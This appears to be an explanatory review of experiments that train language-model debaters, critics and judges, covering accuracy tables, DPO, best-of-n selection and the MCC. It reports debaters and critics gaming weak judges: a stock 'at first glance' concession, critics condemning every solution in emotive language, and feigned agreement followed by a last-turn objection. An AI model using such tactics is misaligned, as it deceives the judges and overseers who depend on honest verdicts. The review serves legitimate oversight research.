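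The debaters learned to win. Bowman reported a gain of about 100 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, which means the trained debater should win about 64% of its debates against the untrained one. Radhakrishnan read about 30 debates without knowing which version had written them and thought the later version's arguments generally used better evidence.

In the main experiment, Radhakrishnan trained the judge on the right answers to 1,586 questions while the debaters practised on the same questions, then tested the judge on 500 others. For comparison, a "blind" judge received the same training but saw only the question and the two answers.

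| Judge's training step | Judge who reads the debate | Blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The rise of 4.6 percentage points comes from training the judge with an answer key, not from training the debaters. Each figure in the middle column combines debates by weaker and stronger debaters, and only the judge changes from one row to the next. When Radhakrishnan used the same judge throughout, the debaters' strength had no strong effect on the judge's accuracy. The experiment also had no single-player baseline, so it can't show what the opponent contributed.

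An earlier run with a fixed judge had led to judge hacking. Radhakrishnan explains in a reply to a reader that the debater learned phrases that persuaded the judge. When defending the wrong answer, it always began by conceding that the right one might seem correct "at first glance" and then claimed that a closer look supported its own. Training the judge alongside the debater solved this, but it requires an answer key. For questions without one, Radhakrishnan proposed training the judge on many tasks with known answers, then fixing its weights and training the debaters on a new task. Bowman called it "a big open question" whether a judge's skill would carry over to a new task.

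### Llama debaters and a fixed judge

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) kept the judge fixed and added the missing baselines. Their debater was Llama-3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. It first learned to imitate debates by people and GPT-4, taken from the studies by Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues. It then practised against itself in debates with two speeches per side. The opening speeches were written independently, and each second speech could respond to the opponent's first.

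The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that Arnesen and colleagues had fine-tuned on human verdicts, about a tenth of which were wrong. Without this fine-tuning, the model agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. The debaters' training used no answer key.

The debater learned through direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method Zhou used, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses to the same prompt. DPO compares the model with a frozen copy of its starting version, which discourages the model from changing too much.

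To get pairs of speeches to compare, Arnesen and colleagues had one debater write two versions of its opening speech. The debate then split into two branches, and in each branch the same debater wrote two versions of its second speech. This produced four complete debates and three pairs. Each speech's score was the judge's final confidence in the debater's answer, averaged over the debates that contained the speech.

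Suppose that confidence is 0.8 and 0.6 in the two debates that begin with the first opening, and 0.5 and 0.3 in the two that begin with the second. The openings then score 0.7 and 0.4. Standard DPO would record only that the first is better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference, by training the model to prefer the first speech with probability

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-7(c_1-c_2)}},$$

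where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the two scores. For the openings, this is 89%. Each pair of second speeches differs by 0.2, which gives 80%. A close call therefore has less influence than a clear win, and models trained this way beat one trained with standard DPO.

Each of two training rounds added 7,512 pairs of speeches from 1,252 questions. Both speeches in a pair defended the same answer, so the training never compared an argument for the correct answer with one for an incorrect answer.

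After training, the debater won 82.5% of its debates against the version that had only imitated transcripts. The judge was four percentage points more accurate when the trained model debated itself than when the earlier version debated itself, equivalent to about 17 more correct verdicts on a test set of 433 questions. The judge had not changed, so this small gain came from the debaters.

Arnesen and colleagues trained a consultant in the same way to argue for an assigned answer without an opponent. The judge accepted the consultant's answer 36% of the time before this training and about half the time afterwards, but became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

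### What competition added

A judge might do better with debate simply because it hears both sides. To test this, Arnesen and colleagues presented the consultant's speeches in three ways and averaged the judge's accuracy over all stages of training:

| Format | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | Speeches for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Speeches for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
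| Double consultancy | Speeches for both answers together | 75% |
| Debate | Speeches for both answers together, with a chance to reply | 77% |

Seven points of debate's nine-point advantage over single consultancy therefore come from giving the judge the case for both answers, which doesn't require the debaters to respond to each other.

The last two points could come from the replies or from the different training. Replies are the less likely explanation, because judges were just as accurate when each debater gave only one speech and couldn't reply. Elasky and colleagues later found the same with much stronger models. For the judge, these one-speech debates have the same format as double consultancy, and the only difference is whether the speakers trained against an opponent. From halfway through training, every version of the debater led to more accurate verdicts than every version of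 the consultant. The difference was statistically significant except in comparisons with the final consultant.

One possible explanation is how the two models used quotations. The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than it had before self-play. The consultant quoted 70% fewer, though this figure was very noisy, and almost all the quotations in its second speech repeated ones from its first. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an unsupported claim looks worse to a judge when it appears beside a well-supported one. If so, an opponent can discourage bluffing without pointing it out.

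GPT-4o, which had played no part in training, also judged the speeches. Its verdicts on the different versions of the debater had a correlation of 0.98 with the original judge's. For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned to exploit the original judge.

### Answers the debaters never gave

Neither training effort measured whether the debaters became better at answering questions. They measured the judge's accuracy, but a developer ultimately wants a model that answers well, and these models always received their answers from the experimenter. (Later experiments let the proposer write its own answer and could check whether it improved.)

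A side experiment by Arnesen and colleagues suggests that the judge's verdicts might have been useful for training a model to answer correctly. Before self-play, they asked the model which answer it would choose to defend, and it chose correctly 66% of the time. When it chose wrongly, the judge still reached the right verdict in 65.7% of debates. A reward based on these verdicts would have favoured the right answer more often than not, even on questions the model got wrong. This is only weak evidence, because the model had learned to argue rather than to answer, and a model trained on the verdicts might have found wrong answers that the judge was more likely to accept.

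Hiding the story from the judge is also an imperfect substitute for a difference in ability. A judge who lacks a fact can learn it from one quotation. In the human debates that Michael and colleagues ran, debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. But a judge who can't follow a proof may still be lost after a debater quotes the crucial line. The mixed results on mathematics and logic in 2024 are some evidence that this difference matters.

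Hiding the story from the judge also limits how long a debate can run. As Bowman pointed out, debaters who keep quoting will eventually show the judge the whole text, and the judge can then ignore their arguments. He wanted to move to GPQA, a set of science questions that specialists can answer but highly trained people from other fields usually can't, even with the internet. In 2023, GPT-4 with a search tool answered only 39% of them correctly, so the available models were too weak to serve as the experts.

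## Self-play training on competition mathematics

Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on competition mathematics. Unlike the teams that used QuALITY, they let the proposer write its own answers and measured whether those answers improved during training. In their early results, the answers improved, but the critic learned to get correct answers rejected.

### The propose–critique–decide game

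The proposer solves a problem, the critic responds to the solution, and the judge decides whether the solution is valid. The two-turn form of the game ends with the critique. In the four-turn form, the proposer then writes a rebuttal and the critic writes a final response.

The proposer reasons privately before writing its solution, and so does the critic before its first critique. The critic reads the finished solution but not the reasoning behind it. The judge reads the visible exchange and never sees an answer key.

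Wells and colleagues chose this form because debaters who could both propose answers often gave essentially the same solution, then either agreed or argued about superficial details. Making one of them a critic produces disagreement without assigning anyone a false answer to defend, although the critic still has to attack correct solutions.

The two debaters receive opposite rewards based on the verdict. In each training step, the model plays eight debates on each of 64 problems. Wells and colleagues compare each reward with the mean reward for the same role on the same problem.

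The eight solutions differ, so a critique can score well merely because the solution it attacked was wrong. This luck averages out over many debates, but it makes the critic's updates noisier than they need to be. Kenton and colleagues' method avoids this problem.

### Better answers and worse verdicts

The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model with 30 billion parameters. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. In a second set of runs, the Qwen model was also the judge. The problems came from the two hardest of the five levels in MATH, a standard collection of competition problems. The debaters could write at most 768 tokens at a time.

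Wells and colleagues compared both forms of the game with RLVR and with a single-player baseline, in which the judge sees only the proposer's case for its own answer. They expected the baseline to do worst and RLVR to do best. Their main measure was the proposer's accuracy on problems held out of training.

| | Llama 3.1 8B as judge | Qwen3-30B-A3B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer's accuracy | Rose under every method: fastest with RLVR, slowest with the single-player baseline, debate in between | Rose under every method, with little difference between them |
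| Judge's accuracy in the four-turn game | Fell sharply after about 50 steps | Fell more gradually |
| Main reason for the fall | The judge rejected more right answers | The same |

The Qwen judge could classify solutions almost perfectly at the start, which left the critic little to add. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that debate helps when the critic has an advantage over the judge, since a critic that is the same model as the judge has no obvious advantage.

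The results in the table come from one random seed, so a repeat could change the order of the methods. Wells and colleagues had also worked harder on the debate prompts than on the prompts for the single-player baseline, which may have widened the gap between the two. They say their other experiments were consistent with these results, but they had not yet done a larger analysis.

### Baseless objections and the last word

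Wells and colleagues read the debates to find out why the judge was rejecting correct answers. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it contained a mistake. It repeatedly called solutions incomplete or inadequate as proofs, and this usually persuaded the weak judge.

In the four-turn game, the critic also learned to withhold its objection until its final response. Its first critique said that the solution appeared correct, and its final response said it was incorrect. The proposer therefore wrote its rebuttal before the critic had objected. In the payoff example above, a false objection was no longer worth making once the proposer could rebut it often enough, but here the proposer had nothing to rebut.

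The reward rule encourages this behaviour. The critic earns reward only when the judge rejects the solution, so it gains nothing by being honest. It also speaks last in both forms of the game, so nobody can correct what it says.

As the proposer improves, the critic has more incentive to make false objections. If half the solutions are wrong, the critic can win many debates by pointing out real mistakes. If 95% are right, only one solution in twenty contains a real mistake, and the critic can win the other debates only with a false objection. Easy problems therefore encourage baseless critiques, and successful training on harder problems would eventually do the same.

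Wells and colleagues prompted the debaters to seek the truth, but the critic learned these tactics anyway. They distinguish choices that set where training begins, such as prompts, from choices that set its direction, such as the order of turns and the reward rule. They expect prompts to matter less as training continues. They had tuned the prompts on untrained models, checking that right answers tended to earn more reward, but this check could not have revealed a tactic the critic learned later.

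### How the proposer improves while losing

The proposer doesn't need to win most of its debates in order to learn. It needs right answers to win more often than wrong ones. Suppose its accuracy is $a$, and the judge accepts right answers with probability $t$ and wrong answers with probability $f$. Its mean reward is $at+(1-a)f$. Subtracting this from the average reward for each kind of answer gives

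$$\text{right: } (1-a)(t-f),\qquad \text{wrong: } -a(t-f).$$

The update favours right answers whenever $t$ is greater than $f$, even if both are small. The table compares a judge before and after the critic learns to pressure it. The acceptance rates are invented, and the proposer's accuracy is 60% in both columns.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts a right answer | 0.90 | 0.20 |
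| Judge accepts a wrong answer | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Proposer's mean reward | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Right answer, relative to the mean | +0.20 | +0.06 |
| Wrong answer, relative to the mean | −0.30 | −0.09 |
| Judge's accuracy | 78% | 50% |

In the second column, the proposer loses 86% of its debates and the judge is no more accurate than a coin toss. Right answers are still four times as likely to win as wrong ones, so the proposer keeps learning, but more slowly. If the proposer's accuracy then rises to 90% and the judge accepts right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, the judge's accuracy falls to 27.5%, because there are more right answers for it to reject.

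In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse training with unreliable verdicts and predict that accuracy rises when $t-f$ is positive, drifts when it is zero and falls when it is negative. They then randomly corrupted the test results for Python programs written by a three-billion-parameter model. As predicted, accuracy rose when $t-f$ was above zero and fell when it was below.

The kind of error matters too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, compares two of Rad and colleagues' runs in which $t-f$ was 0.3. The model scored 16.0 when most errors were rejections of right answers and 14.6 when most were approvals of wrong ones, compared with 20.8 for perfect verdicts. Baseless critiques lead to rejections of right answers, the less harmful of the two errors.

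But the errors in Rad and colleagues' work were random, whereas the critic in a debate keeps learning how to cause more of them. Gupta and Joshi note that there is no comparable theory for errors that a model can learn to exploit. If the critic's outbursts eventually worked equally well against right and wrong answers, $t$ and $f$ would become equal and the proposer would stop learning. If they worked better against right answers, perhaps because right solutions looked less familiar to the judge, training would make the proposer worse. Wells and colleagues measured a rise in accuracy, which suggests that neither had happened yet.

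Learning can also nearly stop while $t$ is still greater than $f$. With the acceptance rates in the second column, there is about a 30% chance that all eight attempts at a problem lose. They then all get the same reward, and the proposer learns nothing from that problem. If the rates fell to 2% for right answers and 0.5% for wrong ones, this would happen about 89% of the time. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that learning is slow when a reward barely varies between a model's likely outputs, no matter how accurately the reward ranks them.

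### What else could have raised accuracy

Some Qwen models improve on MATH even when their rewards are unrelated to correctness. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on a 500-problem subset of MATH, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. One possible explanation is that the model was already trained on the problems. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, it could complete the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers still disagree about how much this explains.

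It is unclear whether this affects the debaters. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports large gains for Qwen3-8B, a smaller relative of the debaters' model, after training on incorrect rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports only marginal gains for a Qwen2.5 mathematics model that, like the debaters, had already learned to follow instructions. Wells and colleagues did not report a run with random rewards, which would have shown how much their model gained without useful verdicts. With the weak judge, the differences between methods are better evidence than the rise in accuracy alone that the verdicts mattered, but they come from a single seed.

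In a different criticism, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that the Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems and judge most of the solutions before training. They think this led Wells and colleagues to weaken it artificially by cutting its reasoning off at 768 tokens. Part of the improvement could then have come from the model learning to fit its solutions into the limit, which would not have made it any better at mathematics.

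Wells and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to find problems that are easy to score but on which a large open model can still improve. The criticism weakens their evidence that debate can teach a model to solve harder problems. It affects their finding about the critic less, because the critic's tactics follow from the reward rule, though harder problems would have given the critic more real mistakes to point out.

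### Whether poor verdicts are acceptable

An unreliable judge and a dishonest critic may not matter if a developer deploys only the proposer's answer. Wells and colleagues suggest that a developer who cares only about the quality of answers might accept both. In a post about their own experiments, Kenton and colleagues go further, saying that a lying critic does not mean the protocol has failed, because the critic's job is to attack the answer as strongly as possible. If the answer survives unfair criticism, it should also survive fair criticism.

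This argument assumes that answers keep improving, but a developer would find it hard to tell when they stopped. Wells and colleagues could measure the proposer's accuracy because MATH has an answer key. On a research task without one, the developer would see the proposer losing nearly every debate, either because its answers were bad or because the critic was pressuring the judge into rejecting good ones. The developer could include some problems with known answers as a check, but the proposer might be improving only on those. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that accuracy collapsed when they did not limit the length of critiques, so a critic's dishonesty can eventually make the answers worse as well.

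A critic that always objects would also be useless after training. The doubly-efficient protocols of 2023 would require a user to check an important answer by running a debate, but this would not work because the critic would attack every answer and the judge would usually agree.

Using the same weights for the proposer and the critic creates another risk. Kenton and colleagues worry that rewarding a model for cheating on some tasks could make it more willing to cheat in general. Rewarding the critic for made-up objections might likewise make the proposer more willing to cheat, although the MATH experiment did not test this.

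### Possible repairs

Wells and colleagues suggest having both debaters write their final statements at the same time. Arnesen and colleagues had already used simultaneous speeches in their debates about stories. The critic would no longer have the last word, but it could still pretend to agree and then attack in its final statement, too late for the proposer to answer. The judge would have to disregard objections that first appeared at the end.

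They also suggest a large penalty for the critic whenever the proposer can show that an objection is baseless. The proposer has a reason to call every objection baseless, so the judge would have to decide which ones were. Suppose a baseless objection raises the chance that the judge rejects a right answer from 10% to 80%, and the judge recognises it as baseless 20% of the time. The penalty must be more than 3.5 times the reward for a win to make the objection unprofitable, since $0.7/0.2=3.5$. Suppose also that a true objection raises the chance that the judge rejects a wrong answer from 60% to 95%, but the judge mistakes it for a baseless one 10% of the time. A penalty of 3.5 times the reward then reduces the critic's expected reward by 0.35 of a win, which cancels the whole gain from making a true objection. The penalty therefore works only if the judge can tell true objections from baseless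 ones much better than this one can.

Kenton and colleagues instead limit the length of critiques, which makes it harder to overwhelm the judge but leaves less room to explain a subtle mistake. Wells and colleagues, whose judge chose between three verdicts, also wonder whether defining those options more clearly would help. They don't yet know whether such changes will make the game reliable or whether the critic will keep finding ways around them.

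They had also not yet tested a critic whose weights stay fixed while the proposer learns. Such a critic would not be rewarded for bullying the judge, so it would not learn these tactics. If it improved the proposer's answers as much as a trained critic does, researchers would have little reason to train critics to win. Researchers have begun to study this with less compute by selecting among sampled critiques without updating any weights.

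## Best-of-n selection as a test of the critic's incentive

In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research team in London, studied whether the critic needs to get better at winning or an ordinary prompted critic is enough. They generated many answers, critiques and rebuttals, then calculated, without training any model, what would happen if each player relied increasingly on the ones that did best with the judge.

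### Selection in place of training

In best-of-n selection, a model writes $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score, as Khan and colleagues did with their 16 drafts. Like training, selection makes high-scoring outputs more common, but it doesn't change the model.

Gould and colleagues didn't need new samples for every value of $n$. They collected a pool of $N$ answers to a question and ranked them by the judge's score, from worst (1) to best ($N$). Suppose the proposer draws $n$ answers at random from this pool, putting each one back before the next draw, and keeps the best. It ends up with the answer of rank $r$ with probability

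$$P(r)=\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

The first term is the chance that every draw has rank $r$ or lower, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below $r$. Their difference is the chance that $r$ is the highest rank drawn.

With four answers and two draws, the proposer keeps the top answer with probability $1-(3/4)^2=7/16$. More draws concentrate the choice further:

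| Rank of answer | One draw | Two draws | Ten draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (best) | 4/16 | 7/16 | 94.4% |
| 3 | 4/16 | 5/16 | 5.5% |
| 2 | 4/16 | 3/16 | 0.1% |
| 1 (worst) | 4/16 | 1/16 | almost 0 |

Whether best-of-n selection helps depends on how the judge ranks the answers. If one of the four answers is right and the judge ranks it first, keeping the judge's preferred answer from two draws raises the proposer's accuracy from 25% to 44%. If the judge ranks the right answer last, accuracy falls to 6%.

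### A critic that selects for the lowest score

When a critic is included, each answer has its own pool of critiques, and the judge scores the answer once for each critique. The critic selects for the lowest score, so the same formula applies with the ranking reversed. With four critiques and two draws, the critic uses the most damaging one with probability 7/16. The answer's value is the average of its scores, weighted by these probabilities, and the proposer then selects among answers by value.

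The next table shows two invented cases, each with a wrong answer and a right one. "Ordinary critic" means a single draw, which is equivalent to averaging over the four critiques.

| Case | Answer | Judge's score after each critique | Ordinary critic | Best-of-two critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One critique finds a real flaw | Wrong | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| | Right | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
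| One critique makes a convincing false objection | Wrong | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| | Right | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 0.68 | 0.51 |

Stronger best-of-n selection for the critic moves the right answer ahead of the wrong one when the critic's most damaging critiques are true, and does the reverse when they are false. A stronger critic can therefore raise or lower the proposer's accuracy.

When the debate includes a rebuttal, each critique gets a pool of rebuttals, and the proposer picks the one with the highest score. The calculation starts with the rebuttals and works back to the answers. Because every branch already has a score, the researchers can change one player's number of draws and hold the others fixed, which is hard to do in a training run where both players are learning.

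### Twenty-eight questions and a one-word judge

For the main results, the debaters were Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, with its private reasoning turned off. The judge was Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker open model that had to say in one word, "yes" or "no", whether the answer was right. Its score was the probability it gave to "yes" divided by the total for both words, so probabilities of 0.6 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no" would give 0.75. Gould and colleagues repeated the work with two other debaters, GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2, and two other judges, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma 4 12B.

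The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench (competitive programming), ARC-AGI-1 (an earlier set of the coloured-grid puzzles that Elasky and colleagues used) and miniF2F (theorems to prove in Lean). All three have reliable automatic checks. To leave room for improvement, the researchers kept only questions that Sonnet solved in one to four of eight attempts.

For each question, the experiment generated 50 answers, 50 critiques of each answer and 20 rebuttals to each critique, or about 52,500 texts. This cost roughly \$500 per question for the debaters and \$3 for the judge. Another round with 20 replies to each rebuttal would raise the cost to around \$10,000 per question, so the method suits only short debates.

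The researchers measured the chance that the proposer's selected answer was correct, whereas Khan and colleagues had measured the judge's accuracy.

### What the extra rounds did

Selecting answers with the judge alone, without a critic, raised the proposer's accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 percentage points. On the programming problems, the judge approved more of the selected answers, but fewer of them were correct. This is judge hacking without any training, because some of the 50 programs happened to look better to the judge than they were and were selected for that reason.

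| Tasks | Adding an ordinary critic | Adding an ordinary rebuttal as well |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Judge approves fewer answers, accuracy rises | Accuracy rises further |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Accuracy rises | Accuracy rises further |
| miniF2F in Lean | Judge approves fewer answers, accuracy rises | Judge approves more answers, accuracy falls |

Rebuttals helped on two of the task sets, whereas speeches after the critic's opening made no measurable difference in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues. The critics' instructions may explain the different results. The critic in the Elasky experiment could agree with the proposer and seldom objected to a right answer. The Arcadia prompt includes the instruction "You are forbidden from conceding", so every right answer faces at least one false objection and a rebuttal has much more to correct.

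Gould and colleagues don't explain the drop on Lean proofs. A higher approval rate with lower accuracy would fit rebuttals that persuaded the judge to dismiss valid objections. Running Lean would settle whether a proof works, but this judge had to guess without it, and a fluent but false explanation of why a step should work may be hard to tell from a correct one.

A longer debate also contains more text from the stronger model, and the extra text alone might help. To check, the researchers let the proposer reason before answering, up to the combined length of the longest critique and rebuttal. Debate still did better on the programs and puzzles, but the extra reasoning did better on Lean proofs. For those proofs, a developer with a fixed budget would have done better to use it on the proposer's reasoning.

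### What selecting a stronger critic did

Replacing the ordinary critic with a best-of-ten critic made essentially no difference to the proposer's accuracy on any task set. Selecting stronger rebuttals also made essentially no difference. The pattern held on average across the three judges, and also on 30 questions chosen at random from those that Sonnet solved sometimes but not always.

On the programming problems, selecting a stronger critic had a noisy or negative effect when there were no rebuttals. With rebuttals, the effect looked slightly positive when selection was also strong for the proposer, but the 95% confidence intervals were too wide to tell whether it was real.

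The results behind this average differed between problems. Accuracy improved on five of the ten programming problems, where a stronger critic was better at computing an input on which the program fails. On another problem, selection reduced accuracy. The program searched for the cheapest combination of machines using a method that works only if the cost falls to a single low point and then rises. The only objection in even the most damaging critique was that rounding might break this pattern, and its worked example concluded that the program was right in that case.

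One of the problems that improved shows how little the judge could check. A walker starts at the centre of a star with $N$ arms of length $M$ and moves at random until it has visited every point, and the program must give the average number of steps. The proposer had guessed a wrong formula that fitted one sample. In a weak critique, the critic calculated 6 steps for two arms of length one, which matched the formula, and the judge's score stayed at 0.59. The score fell to zero after the strongest critique, in which the critic calculated 4 steps for the same case.

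The right result is 5. The first step reaches the end of one arm. Each trip back to the centre and out again takes two steps and reaches the other end half the time, which adds four steps on average. The strongest critique was right that the formula fails, but it won with a wrong calculation. Gould and colleagues count it as a successful counterexample. But the judge also accepted a confidently stated wrong number that it had no chance to check, and a similar error could lead it to reject a correct program.

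### Many critiques or one strong one

The ordinary critic in these comparisons was a stronger opponent than its name suggests. Each answer's value under that critic was its average score over all 50 critiques, so even a rare good critique counted. In the first case of the invented table, a single random critique would leave the wrong answer at 0.8 three times out of four, while the average is 0.60.

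A follow-up comment on the study separates this effect from the effect of selection by comparing using extra critiques to get a steadier average with using them to find the most damaging one. Averaging had a large effect, while choosing the strongest critique added little except on programming problems with rebuttals. According to the comment, this kind of averaging outperformed a simple majority vote by about 20 points.

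In training, a proposer would usually face one critique per debate, so rewards would have to average out over many updates. A developer could instead sample several critiques of each answer and average the rewards. This would take more compute per step, but it wouldn't require training the critic.

### How far the null result reaches

Ten programming problems are too few to detect a small benefit, and stronger selection makes the estimates noisier because they depend on fewer samples. For example, with 50 critiques and ten draws, the ten most damaging critiques receive 89% of the weight. Adding rebuttals also brought accuracy on the programs and puzzles close to its maximum, which left little room for a better critic to improve it. Gould and colleagues accept that the experiment can't establish whether a stronger critic is useful, unnecessary or harmful. They suggest using harder questions,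 or applying such strong selection to the proposer that it begins to exploit an ordinary critic.

A more basic limitation is the judge's one-word format. Elasky and colleagues found that critics helped judges who checked the critics' claims, whereas this judge had to answer immediately. In a repeat on the programming problems, the Qwen judge reasoned before answering and voted eight times. Accuracy without a critic rose, but the other results barely changed. The one-word format is therefore less likely to have caused the null result, at least for programs.

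The debaters could not reason privately either. A critic that starts writing before it has found the flaw may list several false ones, and the judge may then distrust the real one. Selection can pick the least muddled of 50 such critiques, but a critic allowed to think first might write a much better one. The debaters that Wells and colleagues trained on mathematics could reason privately, so the critics in the two studies are not closely comparable.

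The largest difference between selection and training is that selection carries nothing over from one question to the next. Training keeps reinforcing a tactic that works on every question, as it did with the critic's last-minute objections in the mathematics experiment. Under selection, a tactic that the model rarely uses stays rare and will usually be missing from a pool of 50 critiques. A best-of-n test could therefore miss a benefit of training the critic, such as skill at building counterexamples, or a harm, such as a way to fool the judge on any question.

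Gould and colleagues argue that success under selection is necessary, but not sufficient, for a protocol to work in training. They note that selection moved the proposer's win rate by more than 20 percentage points, far more than a single training update would, and was strong enough to produce judge hacking. This is fair evidence that the test puts real pressure on the proposer, but the claim that success is necessary looks too strong for the critic, because a skill that builds up over thousands of questions could be missing from every pool of samples. Gould and colleagues plan to compare the method with full training runs.

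The result still gives some reason to doubt that the critic must be trained to win. On these tasks, most of debate's benefit came from having a critic at all, and prompting a model was enough to supply one. Training results so far point the other way. In preliminary runs at Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues found that debate with a fixed critic did no better than the single-player baseline.

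## Google DeepMind's comparison of debate with a single-player reward

The runs with a fixed critic were a side experiment in a larger study that Kenton and colleagues published in August 2026. They trained a proposer model on a judge's verdicts, with and without a critic. Without a critic, the proposer learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy rose and then fell. When a critic was trained alongside it, accuracy rose slightly higher and stayed there.

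A single model of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played both roles. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model whose weights never changed. The problems came from a private collection that resembles the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. Half the problems were for training and half for validation, which tests the model on problems it hasn't trained on.

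Working alone, the judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems. The debaters' model started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The judge was weaker than the debaters for most of training, but only by about eight percentage points when debate peaked.

Both debaters reason privately before they write. The critic reads the proposer's finished solution, and the judge reads the solution and the critique. The judge has to decide whether the final answer is right, even if it finds fault with the reasoning. It votes eight times, and the debaters receive rewards of $r$ and $1-r$. A debater that doesn't produce its private reasoning in the required format gets −1 instead. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key only to measure accuracy and to train an RLVR model for comparison.

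After training, they would keep only the proposer's first answer, as Kenton and colleagues explain in their post about the study.

### One batch for two roles

For every problem in a batch, the algorithm picks one turn of the debate at random to train, so the batch contains examples for both roles. It writes the earlier turns once, samples several versions of the chosen turn, and continues each version until the judge reaches a verdict. With a rebuttal, there are three possibilities:

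| Turn chosen for training | Written once beforehand | Sampled several times | Written once after each sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution | – | Solutions | Critique and rebuttal |
| Critique | Solution | Critiques | Rebuttal |
| Rebuttal | Solution and critique | Rebuttals | – |

Only the turn in the third column changes the weights. Each sampled solution receives only one critique, so its reward depends partly on how good that critique is.

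Training two roles at once was less stable, so Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate for debate to a quarter. The proposer therefore learned more slowly than in the single-player runs, where every example trained the model to produce a solution.

### The two-point gain

| Training method | Runs | Peak validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single-player baseline | 3 | 72.63% |
| Debate | 4 | 74.74% |
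| RLVR | 1 | 77.30% |

Debate's peak was 2.11 points above the single-player peak, and RLVR's was 4.67 points above it. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap:

$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63}=\frac{2.11}{4.67}\approx 0.45$$

The 45% figure is uncertain because there was only one RLVR run. Debate would have closed 37% of the gap if that run had peaked one point higher, and 57% if it had peaked one point lower.

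Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher than the baseline's. They acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The calculation also pools four debate runs with different word limits or prompts, though they report that these runs behaved similarly.

### The Matthews correlation coefficient

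If a judge approves more answers, the answers may have improved, or the judge may have become easier to fool. To tell these apart, Kenton and colleagues calculated the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the verdicts and the answer key. The MCC is 1 if every verdict is correct, −1 if every verdict is wrong, and around 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

The table gives invented figures for three judges. Each reads 100 solutions, 70 of them right.

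| | Careful judge | Judge fooled by the proposer | Judge swayed by the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (TP) | 60 | 69 | 14 |
| Right answers rejected (FN) | 10 | 1 | 56 |
| Wrong answers rejected (TN) | 21 | 3 | 29 |
| Wrong answers accepted (FP) | 9 | 27 | 1 |
| Judge's accuracy | 81% | 72% | 43% |
| MCC | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The formula uses all four counts:

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FN\cdot FP}{\sqrt{(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TP+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

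For the careful judge, this is $(60\cdot21-10\cdot9)/\sqrt{70\cdot30\cdot69\cdot31}\approx0.55$.

The judge fooled by the proposer accepts nine in ten wrong answers, but its accuracy is still 72% because most of the answers are right. The MCC is low both for this judge and for the one that rejects nearly everything, so it can reveal hacking by either player.

The MCC is closely related to the condition for learning from unreliable verdicts. Suppose the proposer's accuracy is $a$, the judge accepts right answers with probability $t$ and wrong ones with probability $f$, and it accepts a fraction $p$ of all answers. Substituting these into the formula gives

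$$\text{MCC}=(t-f)\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{p(1-p)}}.$$

The MCC is therefore positive when the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. But it combines verdicts on all problems, while training usually compares attempts at the same problem. A judge could get a positive MCC by accepting answers to easy problems and rejecting answers to hard ones, yet prefer wrong attempts to right ones on each hard problem. Training on that judge's verdicts could make the proposer worse.

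In the single-player runs, the judge's MCC fell steadily while the proposer's reward rose. In the debates, it stayed stable for much longer.

### Knowing when to stop

Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more important than the two-point gain in accuracy. They found the single-player peak of 72.6% by testing the model against the answer key throughout training. A developer without an answer key would see only the reward, which kept rising after accuracy started to fall, so they would probably train past the peak.

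In the debate runs, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and then stayed close to its peak. A developer who stopped training after the peak would have lost little accuracy, so comparing only the peak accuracies understates debate's practical advantage over the single-player reward.

However, slower learning may explain some of the stability. The debate runs used a quarter of the single-player learning rate, and only half of each batch trained solutions, so the proposer may have had less opportunity to learn to fool the judge. A single-player run at the lower rate would have tested this, but Kenton and colleagues do not report one.

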